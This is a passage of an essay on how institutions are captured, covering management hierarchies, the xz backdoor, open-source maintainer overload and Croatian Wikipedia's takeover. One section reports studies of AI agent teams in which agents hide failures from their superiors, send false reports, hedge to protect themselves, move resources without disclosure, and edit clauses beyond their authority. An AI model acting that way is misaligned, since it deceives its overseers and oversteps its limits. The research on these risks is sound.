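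The term "super-perfect" is the weak point, because equal rivals in Tullock's contest never spend more in total than the prize is worth. Something else must explain why managers would compete at a loss. They might overrate their chances or be unable to leave. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, doubted in *Quick Thoughts on Immoral Mazes* (2020) that they are unable to leave. Americans change employers and careers much more often than they did in the 1950s, and people who can leave a bad workplace don't have to outcompete everyone else in it. He also questioned Mowshowitz's claim that such workplaces were spreading, given the growth of start-ups and the decline of the lifelong "company man".

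A reader replied to Demski that mobility may have made things worse. The reader argued that managers used to come up from the shop floor and remembered what the work was like, while their successors often have business degrees and move between industries without ever having made the product. Demski found the point significant and could no longer predict which effect was larger.

### A narrower hypothesis about layers

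In *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* (2023), Raymond Arnold, the Lightcone team member who writes as Raemon, tried to keep the useful part of the argument without the claim about super-perfect competition. The essay describes a company growing one layer of management at a time.

The argument begins with a chief executive and a worker who makes widgets. The executive sees whether customers buy the widgets and the worker sees whether the machine runs, so both are in contact with reality. A single manager between them has weaker contact, but still talks to both. With two layers of managers, the upper layer no longer sees the widgets and has to judge the lower one by reports and rough measures of progress. The lower managers want promotion, so they work on whatever gets measured. With three layers, the people in the middle never talk to anyone who works directly on a real problem, so they judge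 and are judged entirely by appearances.

This would distort information even if nobody changed. If each of three managers drops 20% of the bad news, only about half of it reaches the top. Arnold hypothesizes that the losses also grow, because managers who put advancement first win promotions and then choose people like themselves. If the three managers drop 20%, 30% and 40% of the bad news, only about a third reaches the top.

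Arnold describes the change as a series of generations. At first people do valuable work. Then they favour work that looks valuable to a superior, and later they pretend to do such work. In the last generation, everyone experienced knows that the reports are used to trade favours, and nobody thinks of this as pretending. Arnold treats each step as a separate hypothesis that a reader can accept or reject, though he thinks all of them happen at least sometimes. Reversing the process is harder than preventing it, partly because the people who would have to approve reform owe their positions to the existing culture.

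Arnold gives an example from his own career in which nobody had bad intentions. At Spotify, the music streaming company, he was building a tool to give new employees the right software permissions while a team in another office was building one that overlapped with it. When the teams discovered each other, Arnold was surprised by how quickly he thought of reasons to keep his project going. Both teams carried on for about another year, and neither quite finished its tool.

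### Objections from people who have managed

Several readers with experience of large companies said Arnold's description did not match what they had seen. One had spent about a decade at a firm that grew from 3,000 to 10,000 people and had worked in middle management at several places. He found that people mostly did reasonable things, because office politics was too much work. He saw milder failures, in which managers avoided decisions that would have helped the business but hurt them personally. A senior engineer at Google thought promotions there did reward valuable work. A former middle manager there had seen the opposite. Coaching his staff made them more productive but did not help his career, because nobody above him could tell that he was the cause.

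Another reader asked why, if the hypothesis was right, big corporations kept making better products. In Arnold's model, a company can keep producing value through inertia, but inertia doesn't easily explain decades of improvement. Competition between companies probably limits how far the distortion can go. An oversight body or a research group with no customers doesn't have that limit, and Arnold worried most about organisations of this kind, including those working on AI safety, because they get little feedback about whether their work succeeds.

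Layers of management may not be the cause either. Jackall told Laroche that he had done little fieldwork in decentralised firms but suspected that personal ties mattered even more there. He described a supposedly self-governing organisation of professionals whose chief executive answered each new demand by creating a committee. The committees worked hard and the chief executive praised their reports, but most of their recommendations quietly lapsed. Newcomers thought the organisation was democratic, but he and a small circle ran it.

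Demski pointed to a rival theory in *The Dictator's Handbook*, by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith. It holds that leaders behave well when they need many people's support to stay in office, and badly when they need only a few. On this view, a deep hierarchy is fairly harmless if the person at the top answers to a large electorate. Mowshowitz's account implies that such a hierarchy would be nearly as harmful as any other deep one.

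Arnold admitted that his arguments were abstract and "handwavy", and said it would be fair to ask for research on how often these problems occur and how large they are. He offered to help find out what evidence would persuade someone running a company.

### Measuring the advantage

Psychologists have measured something close to the promotion model's k, the factor by which power-seekers are more likely than colleagues to win a promotion. *Narcissism and Leadership* (2015), by Emily Grijalva and colleagues, combined earlier studies and found a correlation of about 0.16 between narcissism and becoming a leader, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between narcissism and being an effective leader, as rated by other people, was close to zero. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019), by Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé, combined studies of psychopathy and found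 a correlation of about 0.07 with becoming a leader and slightly below zero with effectiveness.

Selection can magnify the effect of these small correlations. Suppose the power-seekers are the 5% of candidates who score highest on the trait, one candidate in five wins each promotion, and both the trait and the qualities that win promotion follow bell curves. A correlation of 0.16 then gives a k of about 1.55, and 0.07 gives about 1.2. After five promotions, power-seekers would hold about a third of the top posts with the higher correlation and about an eighth with the lower. Tougher contests raise k. If only one candidate in twenty wins, a correlation of 0.16 gives a k of about 1.9.

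The result depends on the assumption that the advantage applies again at every promotion. If the correlations instead describe the total difference between leaders and everyone else, k applies only once, and the share rises from 5% to just 8% or 6%. Many of the studies looked at who emerged as leader among people who had recently met, when confidence makes a strong impression. Colleagues who have worked with someone for ten years have more evidence to judge by. Grijalva and colleagues also found that extraversion explained narcissists' advantage, so part of what looks like selection for self-importance may be selection for talkativeness.

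Narcissism is also not the same as putting control ahead of an institution's purpose. A patient, modest person can do that too, and Jackall's managers would have found such a person easier to promote than a narcissist. The measurements make a k of 2 at every step look high, but they can't rule it out for power-seekers who do well on personality tests.

### Choosing leaders partly by lot

If competition gives power-seekers their advantage, removing some of the competition should reduce that advantage. Joël Berger, Margit Osterloh and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (2020), a laboratory experiment with 864 participants. They compared leaders who had won a competition, leaders chosen purely by lot, and leaders drawn by lot from those who had done well in the competition. Very overconfident people who won the position outright tended to abuse it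 for their own benefit. Combining competition with a lottery restrained them, apparently because they could not attribute their success entirely to merit.

A lottery also lowers k directly. Suppose power-seekers are twice as likely as others to win a promotion because they are about 1.4 times as likely to make the shortlist and, once on it, about 1.4 times as likely to be chosen. Drawing the winner from the shortlist by lot removes the second advantage. After five promotions, power-seekers would hold about 23% of the top posts instead of 63%.

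The experiment measured behavior over a single session, but a leader who stays in office for years could forget that luck put them there. A lottery also doesn't determine who is on the shortlist, so people seeking power would have reason to influence whoever draws it up. At Alchemy, Smith's power came mostly from appointing his associates, so a lottery for his own job would have left that power intact unless the company also filled the posts below him by lot.

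### When AI systems fill the layers

Vojtech Kovarik, an AI safety researcher, conjectured in *Recursive Middle Manager Hell: AI Edition* (2023) that similar distortions would arise if AI systems did the work of the middle layers. He noted that some companies already used AI to screen job applications, that some applicants used it to write them, and that academics might soon automate both the writing and the reviewing of grant proposals. In each case, one opaque system would be used to get a favorable evaluation from another. Kovarik expected longer chains of such systems to follow, with vague tasks and little feedback on the overall result, and asked which of Arnold's assumptions would still hold.

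Some replies doubted that many would. A manager thought AI could take over so much routine communication that a director might oversee twelve teams instead of six, so companies would need fewer layers of management. Another reader expected the problems of AI management to differ so much from those of human management that it would be better to study them from scratch.

By 2026 developers were increasingly deploying AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, in teams where a manager agent oversees worker agents. Experiments on such teams have found parts of Arnold's mechanism, including workers at the bottom who hide failures from their superiors. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 widely used agents simple reading, writing and searching tasks in environments the researchers had deliberately broken, for example by making a download fail. An honest agent would have reported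 the failure, but unprompted deception of the user was pervasive across all 11.

Distortion also occurs when an agent in the middle passes information along. In one experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent could see a whole map of targets and told a second agent what they were worth. The second agent had to choose on that information alone, and the incentives rewarded both the team's result and individual advantage. Of 128 reports, 72 were false. The experiment gave the first agent a motive to lie and a partner who couldn't check, so the figure doesn't show how common those conditions are, but Arnold's middle managers are in much the same position.

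*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) is the closest test of the layers themselves. It compared flat teams with teams whose manager could send work back for revision. Reports from the two kinds of team were equally long, but those written under a manager contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". Each round of revision was associated with a 0.14-point drop in the clarity score. First drafts written under a manager were statistically indistinguishable from flat teams' reports, which suggests that the hedging came from the revisions. Some of it may have been justified caution, but it resembles the memos that Jackall's managers wrote to protect themselves when they sensed trouble.

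These experiments lack the part of Arnold's hypothesis in which managers promote people like themselves over several generations. An AI worker has no career to protect unless its designers give it something similar, such as a rule that keeps the highest-rated agents and replaces the rest. A company that lets AI managers do the rating would recreate Alchemy's promotion system, and could do so in days instead of decades.

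AI hierarchies have one advantage over Jackall's companies because they can log every message and every transfer of resources. *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) found that an AI manager's messages revealed less than its allocations did, because its position let it move resources without having to explain why. An overseer who reads only the messages will therefore miss some of what the manager is doing.

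Logs help only if they preserve objections and show unauthorized changes. *EAIR* (2026), a catalogue of risks in companies that use teams of AI agents, gives an illustration in which a security reviewer objects to a product launch, but the final record omits the objection and shows unanimous approval. In another illustration, a sales agent closes a deal by editing liability clauses that only the legal department may change. The lawyers then receive a final draft with the edits unmarked and no record that anyone approved them.

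## The xz software project: an exhausted volunteer and a patient newcomer

The xz project had only one position of power, held by a single volunteer, whereas an ambitious newcomer at Alchemy had to climb through many grades to reach the top. xz is a free program for compressing files. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and xz became a standard part of Linux, the operating system that most internet servers run on. Anyone can read xz's code and send in a proposed change, known as a patch. As the maintainer, Collin decided which patches to accept and published each new version.

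Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan became a co-maintainer of xz and used the position to plant a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Most of the dates come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which lists the project's emails and code changes in chronological order. Jia Tan sent a first small patch on 29 October 2021. More followed, and they look harmless even in hindsight.

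On 22 April 2022 someone signing as Jigar Kumar complained that one of Jia Tan's patches was still pending, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May someone signing as Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of xz still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that his resources were too limited. He added that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might take on a bigger role.

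Kumar wrote on 7 June that there would be no progress without a new maintainer, because the current one had lost interest or didn't care. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but his "ability to care has been fairly limited", mostly because of long-term mental health issues. He added that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Two weeks later, Ens said he was sorry about Collin's health but "the community desires more", and suggested handing over part of the work. On 29 June, 68 days after the first complaint, Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

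The formal rights followed over the next year and a half.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2022 | Jia Tan joins the project's group on GitHub, a site that hosts code |
| 30 November 2022 | Bug reports start going to both Collin and Jia Tan |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes to the code directly |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a new version for the first time |
| 20 March 2023 | Jia Tan redirects alerts from Google's automated testing service to their own address |
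| 19 January 2024 | Jia Tan moves the project's web page to a site they control |

An honest new maintainer might have taken all these steps. Together they meant that the person publishing the software also received the warnings about it.

### The backdoor and its discovery

Jia Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024 and published a version containing it the next day. On affected systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command without logging in. Debian, which assembles Linux and thousands of other programs into a complete system, added the new version to its development branch within two days. Jia Tan also began emailing Richard Jones, an engineer at Red Hat, to get the new version into Fedora, another such system.

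On 4 March, Red Hat's testers started seeing memory errors from xz. Jia Tan published a fake fix to explain them, then a revised backdoor that no longer caused them. Meanwhile, apparently for unrelated reasons, developers of another Linux component had accepted a change that would have defeated the attack in later versions. One security researcher speculated that this had forced the attacker to hurry. In late March someone signing as Hans Jansen, backed by others using unknown names, urged Debian to adopt the revised version, and Debian did so on 27 March.

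Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, had noticed that remote logins on Debian's development version were using a lot of processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) says he first suspected Debian's copy of xz, then found the fault in the official release. He alerted Debian privately on 28 March and the public a day later. He pointed out that he was not a security researcher.

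### Where the slack was missing

Collin lacked time, money and a second person to check the work. He had long thought about finding a co-maintainer, but few people had the skill, the free time and a lasting interest in file compression. With more time he could have let the complaints wait, got to know Jia Tan better, or asked a third person to review the changes. The complaints were effective because they were partly true. Patches were waiting, and a conscientious maintainer finds that hard to ignore.

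The case doesn't fit the claim that power-seekers consume an institution's slack, because Collin had none left when Jia Tan arrived. Jia Tan instead supplied slack, through more than two years of competent work, and gained trust in return. Jia Tan also didn't have to outcompete anyone for the post, as rivals do in the contest for slack.

### Which levels failed

After the maintainer, the next level to fail was the distributors, organisations such as Debian and Red Hat. Jia Tan's release package contained a malicious file that was missing from the public source code, so people reading that code would not have found it. Extra files were common in such packages, and distributors handling thousands of programs generally trusted whoever published them. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* asks why projects ship packages that differ from their public code, but argues that an attacker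 without this route would have chosen another.

Nearly all of these safeguards assumed an honest maintainer, so they failed for the same reason. When the testers found errors, Jia Tan was the natural person to ask for an explanation.

Some protection at the distributor level did work. Distributors test new software in development versions before releasing it to most users, and Freund found that the bad releases had mostly reached only those versions. The attack also relied on a change to login software that Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS had not made, so it would not have worked on them.

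Freund stopped the attack from outside the project. Nobody had assigned him to watch xz, but he had the time and curiosity to investigate a half-second delay. In *XZ Utils Backdoor*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the discovery pretty much accidental and said it came weeks before the backdoor would have entered both Debian and Red Hat Linux. One lucky catch is weak evidence of how often outsiders catch such attacks, because nobody can count the ones they miss.

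### Repair

Debian went back to an older version on the day Freund reported the problem. Full repair took two months and was possible partly because Collin had never given Jia Tan control of the whole project. Collin's account, *xz backdoor*, explains that Jia Tan could access only what was on GitHub. Collin alone controlled the project's main website and its separate copy of the code.

GitHub suspended the accounts of both Jia Tan and Collin, which briefly locked out Collin, the person best placed to help. It restored his account on 2 April 2024. He reviewed the code, removed Jia Tan from the project's email address, and published clean versions on 29 May. He was still working on xz in 2026. Jia Tan had been publishing xz's releases for about a year, much longer than the repair took.

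### Who was Jia Tan?

Nobody has publicly established who controlled the account. Jones (2024), the Red Hat engineer whom Jia Tan had emailed, wrote that "Jia Tan" and "Hans Jansen" were almost certainly not real people's names. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses behind the complaints had never appeared elsewhere online, even in leaked data. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that one person or group invented the complainers to pressure Collin.

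Jia Tan has offered no public defence. Freund considered whether someone had broken into an innocent developer's computer, but thought it less likely because Jia Tan had been discussing the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. If the 2022 complaints were part of the plan, the attacker had intended to take control almost from the start. The patience and skill would fit a government agency, but also a criminal group or one determined person. The intended targets are unknown too, since nobody has seen the backdoor used.

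Collin promised an article on how the backdoor got into the releases, but his page still describes it as unfinished.

### Attempts on other projects

In April 2024 two foundations that support open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, warned that xz might not be an isolated case. Ginn and Arasaratnam's *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* describes a series of similar emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used software for websites. The emails came from different names with overlapping GitHub addresses. The senders demanded urgent security updates without saying what was wrong, and asked to become maintainers of a project they had done little work on. The foundation refused. Its staff saw a similar pattern at two projects outside the foundation and told their leaders and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

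Nobody showed that these senders meant to plant anything. The foundation had a council and written security policies, so the senders could not wear down one tired person. Ginn and Arasaratnam advised maintainers to be wary of messages that make them feel inadequate and to have a second developer review changes even when they come from a maintainer.

That advice is hard to follow alone, and suspicion also does harm, because most people who offer help are honest and a maintainer who turns them all away stays overloaded. The day after the backdoor became public, Wichmann (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, pointed out that an overloaded maintainer would now find it even harder to accept significant help.

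### Money and shared work since 2024

Some funding already existed when the attack came to light. Alpha-Omega, which Microsoft, Google and Amazon fund, supports security work on critical projects, and Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund does so with public money. Ginn and Arasaratnam urged other governments to copy the German fund. Collin opened an account for donations in January 2025, but refused money from people in Finland because of Finnish fundraising law.

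Funding is still uneven. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that many projects lack reliable money for upkeep while AI coding tools give their maintainers more to review. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to find security flaws in important software. According to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), Anthropic promised $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations for open-source security. The credits help people find flaws but don't give volunteer maintainers an income.

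### More flaws than people to fix them

curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, is better protected than xz was. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, works with a security team. The project bans unreadable files of the kind that hid the xz backdoor, and it lets outsiders check that each release matches the public code. In September 2025, as Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes, seven experienced people handled three or four security reports a week. In October 2026, Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026 recorded a stretch of about ten a day, roughly twenty times as many.

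The early AI-written reports were mostly nonsense. By 2026 most were competent, which made them more work because a plausible report takes hours or days to assess. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a company's software cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times as much as the scan.

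curl's maintainers responded by protecting their own time. They stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026 and, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, announced, accepted no security reports at all in July so that they could rest. The flood resumed. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg wrote that "all key maintainers feel strained", and that from 26 October the project would handle less serious flaws in public. This lets more people help, but it also gives attackers a little longer to exploit each flaw. Ignoring minor flaws wasn't an option, because reporters can appeal to have a genuine one officially recorded anyway.

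Anthropic's figures show how far fixing vulnerabilities lags behind finding them. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the company's count in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated it in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
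| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting tripled. Claude had also found many more candidates, 37,966 in all. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those to be real. Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports without that check, in some cases at their own request.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 fixes and says curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws. VulnCheck sells competing vulnerability data. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) traces the difference to what each side counts: Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 flaws as "fixed", while maintainers have released patches for 629. On either count, most of the reported flaws remain open.

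AI can also do some of the repair work, but people still have to check it. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two AI models to patch six serious flaws under varied conditions. The models often fixed only part of the problem or changed how the program behaved. Newer models have since replaced both, so the failure rate may have fallen. Checking findings before reporting them also helps. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which thousands of raw findings became 99 checked reports for six projects.

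The extra attention also brings scrutiny that xz lacked in 2024. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces a fix, an "army of AI-using researchers" searches it for mistakes, so more people like Freund may now examine a suspicious change. But those researchers send their findings to the same few maintainers. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, in which burnout was the main worry about AI-assisted work on large projects.

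Some maintainers are already leaving. In *Daniel's week* of October 16, 2026, Stenberg reported that a member of curl's security team had stepped down, and that the maintainers of Mbed TLS, a widely used encryption library, would stop working on it in April 2027. He doubted that a skilled new team would appear by then. If a stranger offers to take over, the library's users will have a few months to decide whether to trust that person.

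## Croatian Wikipedia: a captured community and its rescue from outside

A small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition of Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020 and used it to spread far-right accounts of Croatian history. They did so even though a Wikipedia edition has too many volunteers for anyone to take it over by wearing down a single person, as Jia Tan did with xz. Editors complained for more than ten years before people outside the edition removed the administrators.

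### Who can do what on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2024) describes the authority above them as limited, because the volunteers in each edition write most of their own rules and choose their own leaders.

| Level | Main powers |
|---|---|
| Editors | Write articles, discuss them and vote |
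| Administrators | Block accounts |
| Bureaucrats | Appoint and remove administrators |
| Checkusers | See technical data, such as internet addresses, that can show one person using several accounts |
| Worldwide community | Holds public discussions, called requests for comment, that can ban a person from every edition |
| Stewards | Volunteers, elected across all editions, who can remove local administrators |
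| Wikimedia Foundation | The nonprofit that owns Wikipedia; its staff can also ban a person from every edition |

One person can hold several of these roles, so the local safeguards work only if the bureaucrats and checkusers are independent of the administrators they are supposed to check.

### How the group took control

The Croatian edition's founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. Kharazian and colleagues call the two most prominent Admin 1 and Admin 2. For a time Admin 1 was "practically the only active bureaucrat", so an editor who wanted to become an administrator had to be on good terms with Admin 1's circle. The founders had left these roles almost unfilled, so the group didn't have to push anyone out. This fits the claim that control spreads first through resources nobody else is using.

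Admin 2 later set up private chat groups, where members agreed on a position before presenting it to everyone else. A steward told the researchers that Admin 2 had installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, one of whom faked technical data to clear Admin 2 during abuse investigations.

The group also ran a network of fake accounts that made its policies look popular, according to the Community Data Science Collective's *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture*. Its members commonly used such accounts to rig elections of administrators, which is easy in a small community. If 20 people vote 12–8 to remove an administrator, five fake accounts can turn the result into a 12–13 defeat. With 200 voters split in the same proportion, it would take 41 fake accounts.

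Opponents who complained risked being blocked. One editor recalled that when someone pointed out the edition's far-right bias, an administrator blocked them for hate speech. Another, who wrote about gay rights and similar subjects, said that administrators repeatedly deleted the edits for supposed faults of language or style.

The best-known distortion concerned Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave deniers' much lower estimates of the death toll the same weight as historians' estimates.

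Al Jazeera's *Are Croat nationalists pushing a political agenda on Wikipedia?* reports an investigator's finding that the administrators believed the edition existed for the Croatian nation-state and should reflect conservative, patriotic views. Kharazian and colleagues wrote to two former administrators accused of leading the takeover, but neither replied. Some of the group may well have sincerely believed they were defending their country. Editors could have debated the edition's purpose openly and voted on it, but the group blocked people who disagreed and used fake accounts in votes.

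### Why complaints failed for so long

The edition's voters had no reliable way to remove an administrator. The Croatian page on administrators described their role in general terms but gave no procedure for removing them, and the edition had no written policy on blocking. If an editor suspected fake votes, only the group's own checkusers had the data to investigate. Elections, appeals and fraud investigations failed together because they all depended on the same few people.

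Many editors left, which made the group's position safer because spotting subtle distortions takes far more volunteer time than inserting them. Croatian Wikipedia is therefore better evidence than xz for the claim that power-seekers use up slack, because in xz the slack was gone before the attacker arrived.

Outsiders knew about the problem. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones 2021), an article in the volunteer newspaper The Signpost, dates editors' complaints from about 2007 and news coverage from 2010. In 2013 critics opened a worldwide request for comment, but the group stayed in control for another seven years. The Foundation's staff rarely intervened in local affairs, and most people at the worldwide level probably couldn't read the disputed articles.

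### How outsiders removed the group

In October 2019, an editor called GregorB opened another worldwide request, which proposed serious action, according to *December discussions around the wiki* (Smallbones and Bri, 2019). By the end of 2020, many of the administrators had lost their positions. In a separate worldwide discussion in November 2020, participants banned Kubura, whom they identified as the group's leader, from every edition. One participant said that Kubura had an "army of socks", or sockpuppets, Wikipedia's word for duplicate accounts.

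Elected stewards removed the administrators, although press reports often credit the Foundation with the rescue. The Wikipedian's *The Fight for Hebrew Wikipedia* also credited the Foundation, then published a correction naming the stewards. A reader commented there that the stewards acted after severe vote manipulation came to light. If so, the fake accounts may have been the group's biggest mistake, because a steward who knows no Croatian can't easily judge an article about Jasenovac but can see that several voters share an internet address.

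The Foundation mostly contributed an assessment, published in June 2021. It hired an anonymous outside expert, a native speaker of Serbo-Croatian with long experience of analysing organised disinformation, who began work in February 2021. The expert found that the group had played down United Nations war crimes convictions of Croatians and relied on biased sources. The Record's *wikimedia bans admin of wikipedia croatia for pushing radical right agendas* lists further examples from the report, including the invented term "yugocommunism" for an alleged communist conspiracy against the Croatian nation, and claims that the European Union had tricked Croatians into joining.

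The expert concluded that Kubura, his duplicate accounts and his followers had captured the edition's administration. Readers can check many of the anonymous expert's claims against Wikipedia's public record of edits, though not the expert's credentials. The assessment came too late to cause the removals, since the Foundation started planning it while the discussion about banning Kubura was under way. Smallbones thought volunteers deserved nearly all the credit, but hoped the assessment method would shorten the next rescue from ten years to three or four. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, admitted to Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of the risks.

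Editors who had left began to return, and the community elected new administrators. By July 2022 they had written basic rules for their own conduct, though a proposed policy on blocking was still under discussion that October. One editor told Kharazian and colleagues that "you can actually work now on Croatian Wikipedia". The editor said the new administrators had welcomed an article on minority languages that would have been impossible before. A newer administrator said that fighting vandalism left too little time for writing rules.

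The expert warned that the banned administrators might come back under new names. He recommended choosing administrators jointly with the neighbouring editions and exploring a merger with them. Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian speakers can largely understand each other, and their editions had split from a shared Serbo-Croatian edition from 2003 onward. Editors then sorted themselves by political outlook, which deprived each edition of people who would have objected. The editions were still separate in 2026.

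### Why the Croatian edition and not its neighbours

The split also affected the Serbian and Bosnian editions, so it can't be the whole explanation. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people in 2022 to find out what was different about the Croatian edition. Five worked across many editions, five were from the Croatian edition, four from the Serbian and one from the English. The researchers coded the interviews line by line and built an explanation from the recurring themes.

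| Edition | Articles | Active editors per month | Devices reading it per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |

"Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community" proposes that capture becomes likely when an edition is valuable to control, outsiders can't easily join its leadership, and it runs on personal relationships instead of formal rules. A determined group could have outvoted the few editors of the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions more easily. But the Bosnian edition had a small audience, and the Serbo-Croatian one attracted people who were tired of nationalism, so neither was much use for nationalist propaganda.

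The Serbian edition was as tempting a target as the Croatian one, but it was open to newcomers from early on. One of its founders said that anyone who edited for a month became an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two became a bureaucrat. Another editor described the community as split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers, so neither side could take over quietly. The edition also had detailed rules for removing administrators, and only accounts at least three months old with enough recent edits could vote. Wikimedia Serbia, a local nonprofit that supports the project, brought in new volunteers and made a takeover more likely to be noticed.

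Giving newcomers powers after a month is less reckless than the xz backdoor makes it seem, if dozens of people have the same powers. The others outnumber a dishonest newcomer, and they can see and undo a bad edit far more easily than a hidden backdoor.

The evidence that openness and formal rules help prevent capture is weaker than it looks, because it rests on one comparison, between the Croatian and Serbian editions. Serbian also has more speakers, 7.3 million to 4.9 million, and its edition had more active editors, which would help against any takeover. Some of the Croatian edition's rules may have been missing because of the capture, since the group in control had good reason not to write them. Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge that none of them speaks the languages fluently and that most of their interviewees already saw capture as a threat. The praise for the Serbian edition's early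 years comes partly from one of its founders.

### Can the rescuer be trusted?

A body with enough power to rescue a community can also capture it. Suppose each of 300 editions has a 1% chance of being captured in a given year, so about three are captured each year. A central body that could appoint the leaders of every edition, and had the same 1% chance of capture, would add three more a year on average. That average would come from a 1% chance each year of losing all 300 at once, with no higher body left to repair them.

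The Foundation has sometimes used its central power. In September 2021, after an internal investigation into what it called "infiltration concerns", it banned several administrators of the Chinese edition. Press reports later accused them of promoting a pro-Beijing viewpoint, meddling in elections and harassing other volunteers, in one case by physical assault. If those reports are right, a public hearing could have endangered witnesses.

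On 30 March 2026 the Foundation banned at least six people from the Serbian edition, including administrators and very active editors. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026), in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, reported three weeks later that the Foundation had published no reasons, as is usual for its bans. Under its policy, such bans are a last resort and require an investigation and the approval of several staff members. A board member of Wikimedia Serbia said that neither he nor the organisation knew how the Foundation had reached its decision. Three other administrators gave up their powers, and editors signed an open letter of protest.

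Serbian magazines had accused the edition of nationalist bias in 2024 and of favouring the government in 2025. One anonymous user called the bans "a huge success for freedom of knowledge and opinion". But an experienced editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six banned users had no apparent connection to each other and included both supporters and opponents of the government. They don't appear to have been an organised faction like the one that ran the Croatian edition, though the Foundation may have had other grounds for the bans.

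The bans complicate the comparative study whether or not they were justified. If they were, leaders of the edition it presents as resilient had committed serious misconduct, and the local safeguards had not dealt with it. If not, those safeguards did not protect the edition from a decision imposed from above. In the comments on the article, one editor pointed out that the Croatian assessment also appeared about seven months after Kubura's ban. Another replied that removing the Croatian administrators had needed little explanation because the complaints about them had been public since 2013.

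Refusing to intervene also carries risks. In an 11,000-word request for comment posted in December 2024, left-leaning editors of the Hebrew edition alleged that a religious-nationalist faction had banned its opponents and then won elections in which those opponents couldn't vote. They said only 3 of 59 blocked editors had regained their accounts. A veteran of the edition replied that most of the banned editors were right-wing and that the accusers had themselves coordinated in private. The Wikipedian found the accusers' evidence more detailed but couldn't rule out that they were wrong. The Foundation had not responded when The Wikipedian's article appeared, and one reader urged it to stay out, partly because most readers of the Hebrew edition could also consult the English one.

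Each apparent success adds to the pressure on the Foundation to intervene again. BestRef's *Croatian Wikipedia* quotes a call, in a 2023 university article, for the Foundation to correct Holocaust distortion in the English edition because it had already intervened in the Chinese, Saudi and Croatian editions "with excellent results". But the Croatian result is better evidence for a more limited kind of rescue, in which the main accusations were public, elected volunteers removed administrators, and local editors then chose the new ones. A captured steward could have removed good administrators this way, but could not have installed replacements without winning a local vote.

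Public accusations won't work where witnesses are in danger. Eissfeldt told Smallbones in 2021 that the Foundation might have to handle such cases through stewards or other trusted users. Requiring elected stewards to review the confidential evidence and approve a ban before it took effect would prevent the Foundation's staff from unilaterally removing an edition's leaders. But it would also slow down urgent cases, and every additional person who saw the evidence could leak a witness's name.

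## OpenAI: a nonprofit board and the company it was meant to control

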